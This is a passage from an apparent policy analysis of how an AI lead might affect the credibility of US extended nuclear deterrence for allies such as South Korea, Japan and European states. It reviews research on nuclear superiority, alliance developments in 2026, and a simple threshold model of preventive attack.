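Kroenig replied that allies do not always act as a team. In the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States pressed Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt. He also asked why those two countries had been so determined to build their own nuclear weapons if they could rely on American ones. This part of the argument is about extended deterrence, because it depends on whether an enemy of Britain should expect to face the United States as well.

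Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, corrected an error in Kroenig's data and used a method better suited to small samples. The effect of superiority then narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.072, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). Having a secure second-strike force predicted success more consistently, though they warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few crises.

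Nuclear superiority does not seem to prevent crises either. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* (Suh, 2023) found that nuclear-armed states were no less likely to start a crisis with an opponent that had the superior arsenal. One possible reason is that leaders do not judge the balance by counting warheads. *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (Logan) used Cold War archives and interviews to show that American and Soviet leaders judged it subjectively and inconsistently. Leaders would probably find an AI lead even harder to judge, because there is nothing like a warhead to count.

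The evidence that nuclear superiority makes patrons bolder is weak. An AI lead might make their guarantees more believable than a larger arsenal ever did if it removed the danger of retaliation. For that, the patron would have to be able to defeat its rival's second-strike forces, which most specialists think unlikely.

### Doubts about American guarantees in 2026

South Korean worries about American protection led the two countries to create the Nuclear Consultative Group in 2023. The group met in Seoul in June 2026, amid concern that North Korea was expanding its capacity to make nuclear material for weapons, according to AsiaOne's *US, South Korea hold nuclear deterrence talks as North Korea expands* (2026). The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence next week* (2026) reported plans for further talks in December. The allies also practise combining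 South Korean conventional forces with American nuclear ones. But Sohn's *Redesigning Extended Deterrence in the Third Nuclear Age* (2026) notes that nuclear targeting and the decision to use the weapons remain entirely American.

Washington has meanwhile given Seoul more responsibility for defending South Korea. *The Future of Extended Deterrence with South Korea* (Hersman, 2026) describes an October 2025 summit at which South Korea accepted the main role in its own conventional defence and promised to buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030. The United States reaffirmed its nuclear guarantee, endorsed South Korean nuclear-powered submarines and agreed to support uranium enrichment for civilian use, which would bring South Korea closer to being able to make a bomb. A year later, the allies postponed their annual defence meeting to early 2027, although Seoul had hoped to use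 it to speed up the transfer of wartime command of its forces (Bahk, 2026, *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027*).

In Japan, the prime minister has raised the idea of letting American warships carry nuclear weapons into Japanese ports, which Japan has long prohibited. *Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (Creedon, 2026) attributes this to concern about China's growing forces. Other politicians want to rely less on nuclear weapons. *In Seoul, a Search for Security Beyond Nuclear Deterrence* (Asagiri, 2026) reports that Japanese and South Korean lawmakers met on 16 November to discuss how to reduce nuclear dangers while depending on American protection.

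Europeans have gone further in looking for a substitute. In July 2025 France and Britain signed the Northwood agreement on nuclear cooperation, and a British delegation later attended a French nuclear air exercise for the first time. On 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal, hold exercises with several allies and be ready to send nuclear-capable aircraft to their territory temporarily. He called this "forward deterrence". In *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, Van Hooft (2026) thinks the most concrete result of allies' doubts so far is the spread of accurate conventional missiles in Europe and Asia.

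Specialists disagree even about what the United States has promised. Sohn writes that the US National Defense Strategy of January 2026 leaves out the term "extended deterrence", while Van Hooft writes that the strategy still offers NATO extended nuclear deterrence. Creedon, a former US nuclear official, reads the passage on Europe as keeping the nuclear guarantee, but worries that South Koreans could take the passage on South Korea as encouragement to build nuclear weapons.

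These doubts have little to do with AI. Van Hooft blames China's rise, American demands for Greenland, a war against Iran that Washington started without telling its allies, and threats to leave NATO. Hersman points to North Korean missiles that could reach American cities, China's expanding arsenal, and pressure to reduce American troops in South Korea. Creedon mentions AI only as a field in which China wants to overtake the United States. The cut-off of foreign access to American models in June may have added to the distrust, but the nuclear debate was already well under way.

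A larger AI lead would leave most of these causes of doubt in place, since it would not make a president value Estonia more or want Greenland less. It could do more to ease the worry that American forces are spread too thin. Gasser (2025) warns in *Toward a New Strategic Approach to U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* that if the United States had to fight Russia and China at once, it might have to abandon one region or rely more on nuclear weapons. If AI let the same ships and missiles achieve more, the United States would face less pressure to make that choice.

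### Remedies for ability and remedies for will

During the Cold War, van Hooft explains, the United States made its guarantees more believable by stationing thousands of troops on allied territory, which made it almost impossible for the country to stay out of a large war there. It also built forces for responses short of all-out nuclear war and tried to limit the damage an enemy could do to American territory.

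AI could help with limited responses and perhaps with reducing damage, but it might weaken the commitment that comes from stationing troops abroad. If drones and remote operators replaced many of the American soldiers in South Korea, local defences might be stronger. But an attack that destroyed 500 drones would put much less pressure on a president to respond than one that killed 500 Americans. Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) make the related argument in *Being There* that forces based on an ally's territory show commitment, while forces based nearby leave an enemy less sure what the patron will do.

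| Remedy | Effect on ability | Effect on will |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI | Strengthens the ally's own forces, as long as the patron does not cut it off | Small, and the patron may leave more of the fighting to the ally |
| Joint planning | Saves time in a crisis | Some, because backing out becomes more embarrassing |
| Stationing troops | Improves the local balance | Large, because an attack would kill the patron's soldiers |
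| Allied nuclear weapons | Large, but only after several years | The ally depends less on the patron's will, but the patron may feel freer to leave |

Sharing AI and stationing troops work best together. Better AI would help the ally's army hold out until help arrived, and American soldiers on the ground would make that help more likely. An ally that gave up the troops to get the AI would probably be worse off, unless it could win without help.

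Joint planning has limits that closer nuclear cooperation would not remove. Five NATO countries host American nuclear bombs, and Poland wants to join them. Hersman stresses that such sharing lets an ally's pilots deliver the bombs but gives its government no power to decide whether to use them.

The most direct way for an ally to solve the problem of American will is to build its own bomb, because nobody doubts that a country would fight for its own survival. The think tank Defense Priorities argues that core American allies could defend themselves, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and that the United States should withdraw from unnecessary guarantees. To build a bomb, South Korea would have to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars it from having nuclear weapons, and would face economic sanctions. Hersman estimates that it would also lose more than $20 billion a year in nuclear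 power exports. President Lee Jae Myung strongly prefers to rely on American weapons.

Relying on France would cost other Europeans less, but Poles would have to consider whether a French president would risk a nuclear attack on Paris to defend Warsaw. France has a larger stake than the United States in keeping Russia out of Poland because it is much closer, but it has only a few hundred warheads.

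### Attacking before the lead is complete

The calculation so far assumes that an attacker loses nothing by waiting. But a state that expects a rival's AI lead to become decisive has the usual motive for a preventive attack. If it expects to lose W by waiting, the guarantee deters it only when

q > (G + W) ÷ (G + L)

The attacker in the first row of the table gains 2 if the patron stays out, loses 6 if the patron fights, and thinks a fight is 40 percent likely. It would lose 1.2 on average by attacking, so it holds back if it loses nothing by waiting. If it expects to lose 3 by waiting, the chance of a fight needed to deter it rises from 25 to 63 percent, and it attacks. A lead that would make the guarantee almost unbreakable in two years could therefore make it fail now.

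Preble and Ruiz recall a similar warning from 2006. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press thought the United States was close to nuclear superiority, but they accepted that this superiority might bring on the war it was supposed to prevent.

Some remedies for weak guarantees also risk provoking a rival to act first. Historians such as Marc Trachtenberg argue that Khrushchev provoked the Berlin crisis of 1958 largely to stop West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. Hersman warns that South Korean enrichment plants would tempt North Korea to strike first, and that American nuclear weapons kept permanently in South Korea would be within range of many Chinese and North Korean missiles. A data centre that ran an ally's air defences could be just as tempting a target, especially in the months before it was finished.

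A patron can make an early attack less attractive by strengthening local defences or by reassuring the attacker about how it will use its lead. In this example, defences that halved the attacker's gain would lower the threshold only from 63 to 57 percent. Reassurance that cut the attacker's expected loss from waiting from 3 to 1 would lower it to 38 percent, and the guarantee would be barely enough to deter the attack. But the patron would have to convince an enemy that it would not use its advantage, and even some of its allies are unsure of that.
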